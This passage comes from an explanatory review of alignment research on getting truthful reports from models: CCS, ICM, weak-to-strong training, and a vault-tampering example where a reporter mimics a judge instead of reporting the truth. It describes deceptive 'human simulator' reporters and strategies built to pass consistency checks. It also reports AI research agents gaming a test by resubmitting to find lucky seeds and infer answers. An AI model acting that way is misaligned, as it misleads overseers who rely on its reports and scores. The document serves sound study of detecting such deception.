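A more immediate problem is that the descriptions contain many false statements. When a text was about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

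Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found a worse pattern, in which unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In four released systems they also examined, between 76% and 93% of claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The test compared claims only with the text, so some might still have been true of the model's own processing. Even so, the descriptions were informative enough for another model to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

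Dingeto changed individual claims in the descriptions from one of these systems and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the score still depends much more on the general subject than on specific facts.

Denamganaï treats recognising an activation and telling true descriptions of it from false ones as separate abilities. The reconstructor's score was higher for the right description than for descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the original only in a single false claim, the original scored higher just 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is barely distinguishable from chance. In the SmartVault, a description that was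 right about everything except the diamond could score almost as well as a fully accurate one.

### Changing what the reward measures

Part of the trouble comes from asking for a single reconstruction. Several activations can fit the same description, and the best single guess depends only on their average, μ. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible expected loss is:

**2 − 2‖μ‖**

In their example, an activation points in one of four equally likely directions: up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the loss is 2. A description that narrows the choice to left or right rules out half the possibilities. But the average is still zero and the loss is still 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for giving true and useful information.

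Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", a description that excludes "up" now helps. Across three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. It still rewards whatever helps to predict the activation, which can include false wording. Reconstructing more of the model's state seems to help less. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes systems that reconstruct five layers instead of one, with no clear benefit.

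Denamganaï suggests a reward for distinguishing true descriptions from closely matched false ones. This would address the weakness directly, but someone must first know which description is true. Denamganaï's own test avoided this problem by using only claims that could be settled from the conversation.

Dingeto instead changes the model under examination. Small linear predictors train alongside it and push it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations:

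**model's loss = language-modelling loss + weight × error in predicting the chosen facts**

In the small template-based models, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, new verbalisers were right only 44–46% of the time, although a probe could read the facts reliably. The method also needs correct values for the chosen facts during training, and the vault's owner doesn't have them for scenes where the tampering fools everyone.

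## Rewarding answers that are consistent with one another

Nobody can label the scenes in which tampering fools everyone, but developers can still compare the reporter's answers about those scenes with one another. Christiano and colleagues proposed running the same predictor on many inputs and penalising patterns in the answers that a person would find implausible, even if each answer looks reasonable on its own:

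**total loss = answer loss + weight × implausibility of the answers taken together**

To compute the penalty, developers choose a quantity, such as the diamond's location, and list its possible values. They run the predictor on many scenes and count how often the reporter gives each value. A person then scores how implausible those frequencies are.

Suppose two scenes have almost the same actions and footage, but a visible edge of the photograph reveals the tampering in only one. A human simulator reports tampering in that scene but not the other. Someone who compares the two answers may suspect that the reporter mentions tampering only when people can see it. The penalty on answers that jump uses the same clue, but it needs a predictor whose activations change smoothly, while here a person compares the scenes.

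### Correlations that give a simulator away

Christiano and his co-authors also describe a less obvious pattern. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one location in memory, and the predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera. Of these plans, 49% lead to tampering that makes the diamond look safe, and 1% stop the robber. People can see the memory access but don't understand its effect, so they put the chance of tampering at 1%.

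The diamond looks safe in about half of these scenes. When it does, the judge thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations. Either explanation is enough on its own, so the judge almost never believes both. Over all the scenes, a human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time, but both less than 1% of the time. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of scenes.

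The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of scenes, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two were independent. A penalty on the negative correlation therefore favours the direct translator. People can apply this penalty without understanding the memory trick. They expected the diamond to look safe in 2% of these scenes, but it looks safe in 50%, so they know their understanding is incomplete.

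### A reporter that learns to look consistent

An ordinary human simulator treats each scene separately. To pass consistency checks across scenes, it would have to account for the other scenes developers might compare with the current one, and there could be an enormous number of them. Christiano and colleagues hoped that answering honestly would then take the least computation, which would make a speed penalty more promising.

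Their counterexample is a reporter that adjusts its answers to look consistent. It starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for pairs of facts whose correlation would look suspicious, and weakens that correlation without changing what the answers imply about the footage. In the memory example, it could report tampering and a successful defence together more often, without having to identify the scenes where tampering took place.

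They suspect that some untruthful strategy can always pass the consistency checks, because otherwise those checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. People often have to choose among several consistent stories, and they do so partly by preferring simple explanations of a kind that has worked before.

The strategy might still be slower than the direct translator. The reporter has to identify the direction in which the judge's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor on many scenes. But a model of intermediate size could reveal the same errors. If the judge's Bayes net has *N* nodes, the intermediate one 2*N* and the predictor's 10¹² × *N*, the reporter can run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than the direct translator. Christiano and his co-authors call this argument "very far from watertight". It assumes that a good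 intermediate model exists, and they think some other consistency check might give the direct translator a large advantage in speed.

They also suggest using consistency to shorten the translator. A person can know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle without knowing which arrangement of quarks makes one. Developers could specify only these facts and search for a translation that fits them, instead of penalising the reporter for the full definition. But the human simulator's account of diamonds also fits these facts, so the search needs some way to exclude it.

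The idea that most excited them was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, if the diamond is in the room at minute 10, it is probably still there at minute 11. A direct translator's answers follow this rule because the predictor links the two facts, perhaps through a strong connection between two neurons, whereas a simulator's answers follow it because the judge looks for coherent explanations of the footage. A penalty could favour the translator's kind of reason, but they had no definition of a "reason" that developers could compute.

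### Contrast-consistent search

A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tried a much simpler consistency requirement on real language models. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels and looks for a direction in a model's activations that gives probabilities meeting this requirement.

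For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that ends with "Yes" and another that ends with "No", and record the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they treat the "No" activations the same way. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word. A linear probe then turns the two activations into numbers between 0 and 1: *p* for the statement and *q* for its negation. Training adjusts the probe to lower the average of:

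**loss = (*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²**

The first term is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by requiring one of the two numbers to be close to zero.

| *p* | *q* | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
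| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final answer depends on the average of *p* and 1 − *q*. In the top row this is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

A probe that gives every true statement 0 and every false one 1 also has zero loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and his co-authors picked the end that gave higher accuracy on their labelled test questions, though they describe a way to choose without labels in principle. The vault's owner could choose by using a few easy scenes.

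The tests covered six models and ten sets of questions about film reviews, news topics, common sense and other matters. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, excluding one model that had trained on nine of the ten sets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any general bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

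"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested whether CCS could find knowledge that a model doesn't express by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA behaved much the same when the preceding answers were correct, which weakens this evidence. The unusual format may have confused the model, rather than the wrong answers leading it to imitate errors while knowing better. The accuracy of CCS also held up only with activations from the part of the model that reads the question. With activations from the part that writes the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

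### Why the judge's belief fits the loss too

The judge's beliefs about the diamond are as consistent as the truth. In the scene with the photograph over the lens, a probe that tracks the truth assigns 0 to "The diamond is in the room" and 1 to its negation. A probe that tracks the judge's belief assigns 1 and 0 instead, and both probes have zero loss.

The confidence term can even favour the human simulator. Suppose the predictor's estimate is a 30% chance that the diamond is safe, but convincing footage would leave the judge 99% sure that it is. An honest probe gives 0.3 for "the diamond is safe" and 0.7 for its negation, with a loss of 0.09. A probe for the judge's belief gives 0.99 and 0.01, with a loss of 0.0001.

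Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem arises for any way of sorting the questions into two groups, even an arbitrary one such as whether the number of letters is even. A probe has zero loss if it gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text for one group, and the reverse for the other.

Their second theorem covers probes that give values between 0 and 1. Wherever a probe's answer differs from the answer someone wants, they replace *p* with 1 − *p* and *q* with 1 − *q*. For *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, this gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, because it looks only for numbers near 0, so the theorem uses a corrected version that treats 0 and 1 alike:

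**confidence term = min(*p*, *q*, 1 − *p*, 1 − *q*)²**

This term is 0.01 before and after the switch, so the total loss is 0.02 in each case. Switching answers this way can turn any probe into one that gives any chosen answers, with no change in the loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never find them. A defender of CCS can therefore reply that truth is the consistent feature that training finds most easily. The method then depends on *salience*, or how prominently the model represents a feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes CCS as subtracting the most salient difference, the final word, and assuming that the next most salient one is knowledge.

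### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption by adding other features to the text. They asked a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two other methods that use no labels then classified the reviews no better than chance. The other two methods identified the added word very accurately. CCS identified it perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting point.

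The methods didn't always find the added words instead of the correct answers. On a set of questions about the topic of a text, the model represented the correct choice more prominently than the random word, and the other two methods still found the correct answers, while CCS sometimes found the answers and sometimes the words. This fits the explanation that methods trained without labels find whatever the model represents most prominently.

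Another experiment came closer to human simulation. Farquhar and his co-authors chose an opinion of the review at random, and the prompt attributed it to Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with. The unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was clear.

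Real text seldom repeats an opinion in a fixed phrase, so they also tried leaving the opinion unstated. In the prompt's examples, Alice identified the topics of texts correctly except when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though the same probes did well on other topics. The other unlabelled methods mostly gave the right topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL was resistant to the effect.

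These results don't prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and his co-authors acknowledge that when her opinion appears in the text, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in her opinion. Either way, the probe doesn't measure what the model knows about the review.

They also argue that adding more consistency checks will not solve the problem. A powerful language model probably represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because knowing them helps it predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs is roughly as coherent as the model's own knowledge. A consistency check on "and" or "if" would therefore exclude the banana and shed examples more easily than it would exclude a sensible person's mistaken opinion.

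### Internal coherence maximisation

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels that a pretrained language model can predict from one another. They argue that this overcomes the weakness Farquhar and his co-authors found, because the labels should all express a single concept that the model understands.

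ICM gives each complete set of labels *D* a score:

**U(*D*) = α × P(*D*) − I(*D*)**

To calculate P(*D*), the method shows the model all the labelled examples except one and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the results. I(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true". The constant α sets the balance between P(*D*) and I(*D*).

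Suppose the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. Then P(*D*) = 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each has a probability of 0.5, P(*D*) is about −2.77. Wen and his co-authors start with α at 50, which gives the first set a score of about −21 and the second about −139.

Giving every example the same label would maximise predictability, so the score also penalises contradictions. But at this value of α, a contradictory pair lowers the score by only 2, about as much as a 4% fall in the probability of one label. Maximising the score therefore left many contradictions, which the procedure has to repair directly.

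Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
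4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount *d*, it accepts the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on.

At a temperature of 10, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it accepts less than 1% of such changes. Accepting these changes early on helps the search escape a poor set of labels. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

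Wen and his co-authors then trained Llama models on the labels. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of the same models trained on other labels.

| Task | Correct labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

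The fourth task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and the correct answer in the test was the majority view of four people. Training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labels from individual crowd workers. In the blog task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that would have stayed hidden with human labels.

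The researchers also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using rewards from a model trained on ICM's labels. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so they measure how well the assistant pleased a judge and provide little evidence about its honesty.

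### Poems about the sun, and what predictability adds

To show a limit of ICM, Wen et al. invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word, and told it just to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The preference is simple and consistent, but it doesn't match the model's concept of a good poem, and ICM had no labels that would reveal it.

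The vault's owner has the opposite worry, that a model may understand a judge's mistaken beliefs very well. If ICM labelled every vault scene by what the judge would believe, the labels would contain no contradictions, and a model that understood people could predict each one from the rest. Mutual predictability excludes arbitrary labellings such as random words, but it doesn't distinguish the truth from any other concept that the model can apply reliably.

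The misconceptions task is the best evidence that rewarding consistency can still favour truth over a rival concept. Wen and colleagues took the task from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, so "what people commonly believe" was a possible rival. ICM's labels nonetheless led to 90.9% accuracy. However, Wen and colleagues explicitly asked the model in the prompt whether each claim was true, which may have pointed it to the right concept. They also cannot rule out that the Llama models had seen these questions and their answers during pretraining.

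Logical consistency contributed less than the method's name suggests. Without the check for contradictions, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse. On the choice between replies, the search nearly always ended up giving every example the same label. The authors therefore credit most of their success to mutual predictability.

### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests were too easy. Those tests mostly used datasets where no feature was more salient than the truth, "true" and "false" were equally common, and every question had an answer. The researchers built datasets without each of these advantages.

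They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, without any training as chat assistants. For each task, a method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, or both. The comparison covered these approaches:

- asking the model directly, or showing it examples with random labels, as baselines
- bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt and labels the examples again
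- CCS, and a probe along the direction in which the paired activations differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component
- a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger
- prompts and probes that used the correct labels, as an upper limit.

They replaced ICM with bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute and which earlier work had found to produce similarly accurate labels.

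#### A salient feature other than truth

In the first test, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. Canavan and his co-authors added a sentence in which a professor gave an answer that matched one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when they instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense.

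They suggest that agreement with the professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they infer it from the same failures it is meant to explain. Separately measuring how much each feature contributes to the activations would strengthen the explanation.

The professor resembles the judge in the vault example, since both hold a coherent opinion that may be wrong. In one respect the test is easier for a dishonest reporter than the vault example, because the prompt states the professor's answer, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

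They got similar results without adding anything to the text. Statements from a fact-checking website were labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Changing the question in the prompt therefore usually did not change which feature the methods found.

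#### Mostly one kind of example

Tampering would be rare in most collections of vault footage. Canavan and his co-authors used sequences of computer commands to imitate this, and some sequences downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They measured how often a method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. Random ranking would score 0.5.

When 99% or all of the unlabelled sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparisons of numbers scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger Llama model. It never used the unlabelled sequences, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. With the smaller model it scored only 0.67, whereas CCS could reach 0.75 with that model when half the sequences were safe.

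A method could also have gained accuracy from differences in style, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

On the maths problems, CCS and the principal-component probe did at least as well with only wrong solutions in the training set as with a balanced set, but much worse with only correct solutions. The first result is unexpected for CCS because it subtracts the average activation of all the texts that end in "true". If every solution is wrong, all those texts are false, and the subtraction should remove the signal for falsehood along with the signal for the last word. Nobody has explained why the two kinds of imbalance had different effects, so developers cannot easily predict when imbalance will do harm.

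#### Questions without an answer

In the last test, maths solutions were mixed with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and his co-authors measured this by *relative confidence*, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences among the maths solutions:

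**relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) ÷ Var(equal mixture of both)**

Relative confidence is 50% if the two kinds of text have identical scores, and 90% if their averages are the same but the maths scores have nine times the variance.

Every method without access to correct labels for the mixed set stayed below 60%, even though some ranked correct maths solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. The methods were about as confident about contested opinions as about arithmetic. The CCS loss partly explains this overconfidence, because it penalises a probe for giving 0.5 to both a statement and its negation, which is the honest response when there is no answer. But methods that don't use that loss were also overconfident. In the vault example, a reporter with this flaw would give a firm answer about the diamond even when the predictor could not tell where it was.

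### How far the remedies helped

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combines consistency on the hard examples with labels on the easy ones:

**total loss = loss on easy labels + weight × CCS loss on hard examples**

This is a standard consistency regulariser. The researchers hoped that the unlabelled examples would show which concepts were salient in the hard task, and that the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones.

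The other remedy is to combine many probes, on the theory that one of them may track the truth even if the most salient one does not. The experiments used 128 or 256 probes, either random or based on successive principal components. In one version, a probe's sign was reversed unless it agreed with the growing group more than half the time. In another, probes that ranked the easy examples well were given more weight.

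Both remedies sometimes did better than the older methods, but neither worked reliably. The clearest success was on the fact-checking statements, where combinations of principal-component probes were the only methods whose answers did not match political leaning more closely than accuracy. But adding a consistency penalty can also make a good reporter worse. On the computer commands, the combined loss did worse than easy labels alone. With mostly safe examples and the larger model, it scored no more than 0.75, while the probe trained only on comparisons of numbers scored 0.87.

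Combining probes by agreement also fails if most of them respond to the professor's opinion, because they will outvote the few that respond to the mathematics.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes another remedy, which is to group similar pairs of activations and subtract a separate average for each group, to remove salient features besides the last word. Canavan and his co-authors applied it to the maths problems with the professor's opinion and found no appreciable gain in accuracy for CCS or for the principal-component probe.

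These tests leave out some approaches, including training the whole model on generated labels, which is how Wen and his co-authors got their best results. But the researchers gave the unlabelled probes an advantage by using the correct answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true". Those answers wouldn't be available for a task that nobody can check.

### Whether truth is the most salient consistent feature

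All these methods work only if truth is more salient than any other feature that passes the same checks. Burns and colleagues give the most direct evidence that it is. They got 70.1% accuracy by taking the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, compared with 71.2% for CCS, so truth often lay along the direction in which the pairs differed most. A few examples were often enough to find it, and sometimes a single pair was. Probes trained on one kind of task also usually worked on others, which would be surprising if they had found something peculiar to one dataset.

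The same result is evidence against the importance of consistency, because finding the principal component doesn't require probabilities to add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Pairing each statement with its negation seems to account for most of both methods' accuracy, because it cancels nearly everything except truth and the last word. An opinion in the text does not cancel, because only one member of each pair agrees with it.

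Truth was therefore salient mainly in tests where nothing else competed with it. The professor, Alice and the political statements show that an opinion can be more salient than the truth, as the judge's might be in the vault. But some predictors might not represent the judge's opinion prominently. A language model has to represent what people think to predict what they write, whereas a model that predicts camera footage may have much less use for the judge's beliefs and more for the diamond's location.

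Training can also change what is salient, as T5-FLAN-XXL's resistance to Alice's opinion suggests. But most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and they don't show whether truth becomes more or less salient as models grow stronger. ICM matched correct labels more closely with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than with an 8-billion-parameter one. More capable models may also become better at representing what other people believe, which would strengthen the rival features.

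Developers can add a random opinion to their prompts and check whether the answers follow it instead of the truth. Farquhar and his co-authors recommend such checks for any new method. Passing shows only that the answers don't follow the opinions developers inserted. Canavan and his co-authors warn that when nobody can label the correct answers for the real task, a failure may stay hidden until it does serious damage.

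Another way out, suggested by Collin Burns, is to list all the features that behave like truth and then work out which one is the model's own knowledge. He expected the list to be short, but Farquhar and his co-authors expect it to be long, because a language model has reason to represent the beliefs of many people and groups. Even if the list had only two entries, the truth and the judge's belief, the vault's owner could not tell from the easy scenes which was which.

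## Training a model to go beyond faulty labels

Methods that use no labels cannot distinguish the feature developers want from other consistent features. Developers could instead train the model on the judge's labels, including the mistaken ones, and add a term to the loss that lets the model depart from a label when it is confident in a different answer.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested such a term at OpenAI, a year after Collin Burns and others had introduced contrast-consistent search. Their judge was a small language model, trained on correct labels but still often wrong. Its predictions on new questions became the labels for a much larger model. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do the task, and measured success by the share of the gap that the weak labels recovered:

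**gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model)**

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 70% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 50% of the gap. A strong model that copied the weak model perfectly would also get 60%, and so would recover none of it.

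### The confidence loss

The extra term, called an auxiliary confidence loss, rewards the strong model for agreeing with its own current answer:

**total loss = (1 − α) × CE(*f*, *f*ʷ) + α × CE(*f*, *f̂*)**

Here *f* is the strong model's probability that the answer is "Yes", and *f*ʷ is the weak model's. *f̂* is the strong model's answer, rounded to 1 if *f* is above a threshold and to 0 if not. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. The threshold moves so that half the examples in each batch count as "Yes", because the datasets were balanced. Over the first fifth of training, the constant α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest models and to 0.5 for the others. In the general form of a regulariser, an α of 0.75 corresponds to a weight of 3.

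The two terms together have the same effect as training towards one target, (1 − α) × *f*ʷ + α × *f̂*. Suppose a photograph covers the vault's lens. The judge gives a 0.9 probability that the diamond is in the room, and the strong model gives 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the strong model's answer rounds to 0, so at α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, which is close to the strong model's original 0.2. Without the extra term, the target would be 0.9.

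At this value of α, the model's own answer outweighs the label on any single example, however sure the judge is. The labels therefore have the most influence early in training, while α is small. The method assumes that the model learns the task during this period but not the judge's mistakes. This requires that the model's confident disagreements with the judge are mostly right and that the judge's mistakes are hard to imitate.

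### Where the extra term helped

Burns and his co-authors used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task, and the confidence loss was the best method on only one.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About 25% (smallest judge, largest model) | Confidence loss: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest judges, above 40% with judges closer in size | Training through models of intermediate size, which helped the largest models most |
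| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | Further unlabelled training on the conversations: 10–20 points more |

The threshold partly explains why the method didn't spread further. It requires a small set of possible answers, and developers must know how common each one is, so it can't be used for choosing among many chess moves. Even on the language questions, the term made smaller strong models slightly worse, and it did little when the two models were close in size. Simpler confidence terms also gave bad results when one answer was much more common than the other, as "No tampering" would be for most vault footage.

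Where the confidence loss worked, it seems to have done so as intended, by making the strong model less likely to copy the judge's mistakes. With ordinary training and a much weaker judge, the strong model often improved at first, then got worse as it learned those mistakes. Stopping training at the model's peak, which requires knowing the true answers, would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap. With the confidence loss, it would have recovered only about 5 more, because performance fell less after the peak.

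Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay, a practical form of the complexity penalty, and found no significant improvement. This isn't strong evidence against complexity penalties, because their models were poor at imitating the judge. A penalty could matter more for a model that can easily fit the judge's mistakes.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

Larger models copied fewer of the judge's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded copying. But these models had learned from human writing, which would teach them to represent what people think far more than the quirks of a small language model. Burns and his co-authors therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic about human judges.

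One experiment tested an extreme case by ending every question with a sentence that stated the weak model's answer, so that imitating the weak model took no skill. Compared with the original questions, the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but it lost most of its advantage.

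Another experiment held the judge's accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of mistakes it made. When the researchers flipped labels at random, a linear probe trained on them became much more accurate than the labels. When the judge was a probe using some of the strong model's features, the strong model could reproduce its answers exactly, and the student barely improved on the judge. Knowing that a judge is right 80% of the time is therefore little help in predicting what a model will learn from it.

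In the photograph example, the term can worsen a mistake that the model can learn. Suppose earlier labels have taught the strong model that normal-looking footage means "Yes", and the probability it gives "Yes" has risen from 0.2 to 0.7 by the time α reaches 0.75. Its answer now rounds to 1, so the target becomes 0.225 + 0.75 = 0.975, which trains the model to be more confident in the mistake than the judge was.

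The confidence term also leaves the human simulator with a lower loss than the direct translator, as we would expect from Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable mistakes. When the labels are firm and split evenly between "Yes" and "No", both reporters can match their own rounded answers, so the mislabelled scenes still raise the direct translator's loss for any α below 1. The confidence term can still help if gradient descent starts near the truthful answers and the term keeps it there, which also depends on how fast the model learns the mistakes.

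### Work from 2025 and 2026

Theorists have since worked out when a strong model can outperform a weaker judge. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites an early result that this happens when the strong model cannot fit the judge's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations as the strong model's larger capacity, heavier regularisation, and ending training before the model learns the judge's mistakes.

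Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a linear model trained with squared error inherits the part of the judge's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of judges have the same average squared error of 5, but the model trained on one group's labels ends up with an error of 3 and the model trained on the other's with 6.

Developers can't find out which case they are in by collecting more unlabelled data. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the judges' labels and the trained models are all identical, but the truth is different. Training on the first judge's labels reduces the error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. Developers could tell the cases apart with correct labels, and the number needed to choose among judges doesn't grow with the size of the model's representation.

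More data of the same kind may not help either. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a model trained on biased labels does not reach the truth even with unlimited data. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between weakly supervised models and those trained on correct labels, and notes that confidently wrong labels do harm when conditions change. It proposes learning when to trust the weak model.

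The largest reported gain comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, not including the confidence loss, to predict which chat reply people prefer. The best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods and recovered 97% within five days.

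One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, trained a contrast-consistent probe and gave little weight to examples where the probe disagreed with the judge. Another, which recovered 78%, estimated when the judge was likely to be wrong, based on the judge's confidence, the strong model's prediction, and whether that prediction stayed the same when the question was reworded. It then corrected the labels and trained on them.

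These scores may be too high, because the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked. Some used this to pick random starting points that happened to score well, or to work out individual test answers. When the researchers tried two of the methods on maths and code, one worked on both and the other failed on code. They also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training, but the gain of half a percentage point was within the noise. The model's own preferences were too weak a signal to correct the labels, although Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for them might have helped.

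### Telling the model how good the judge is

Harris and colleagues start with the mistakes that the confidence loss handles worst. They accept that a strong model may correct some of its judge's errors unaided, but if the judge has a simple habit, such as rewarding agreement, learning that habit can reduce the loss so much that training will teach it to the model. Their method, evaluation-conditioned training, adds a description of the judge to each training prompt rather than a term to the loss, so that the model can learn the mistakes as facts about that judge instead of as part of the right answer. After training, the developers describe an ideal judge in the prompt.

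In the vault example, a training prompt might mention that a casual viewer with one camera labelled the scene. Later prompts would ask for the answer that would satisfy someone who knew everything that had happened.

Harris and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on political texts written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt described the viewpoint of its text. The test prompts described an unbiased viewpoint, which no training prompt had described. Another model then checked whether the trained model treated requests from opposite political sides equally, using 1,350 pairs of requests.

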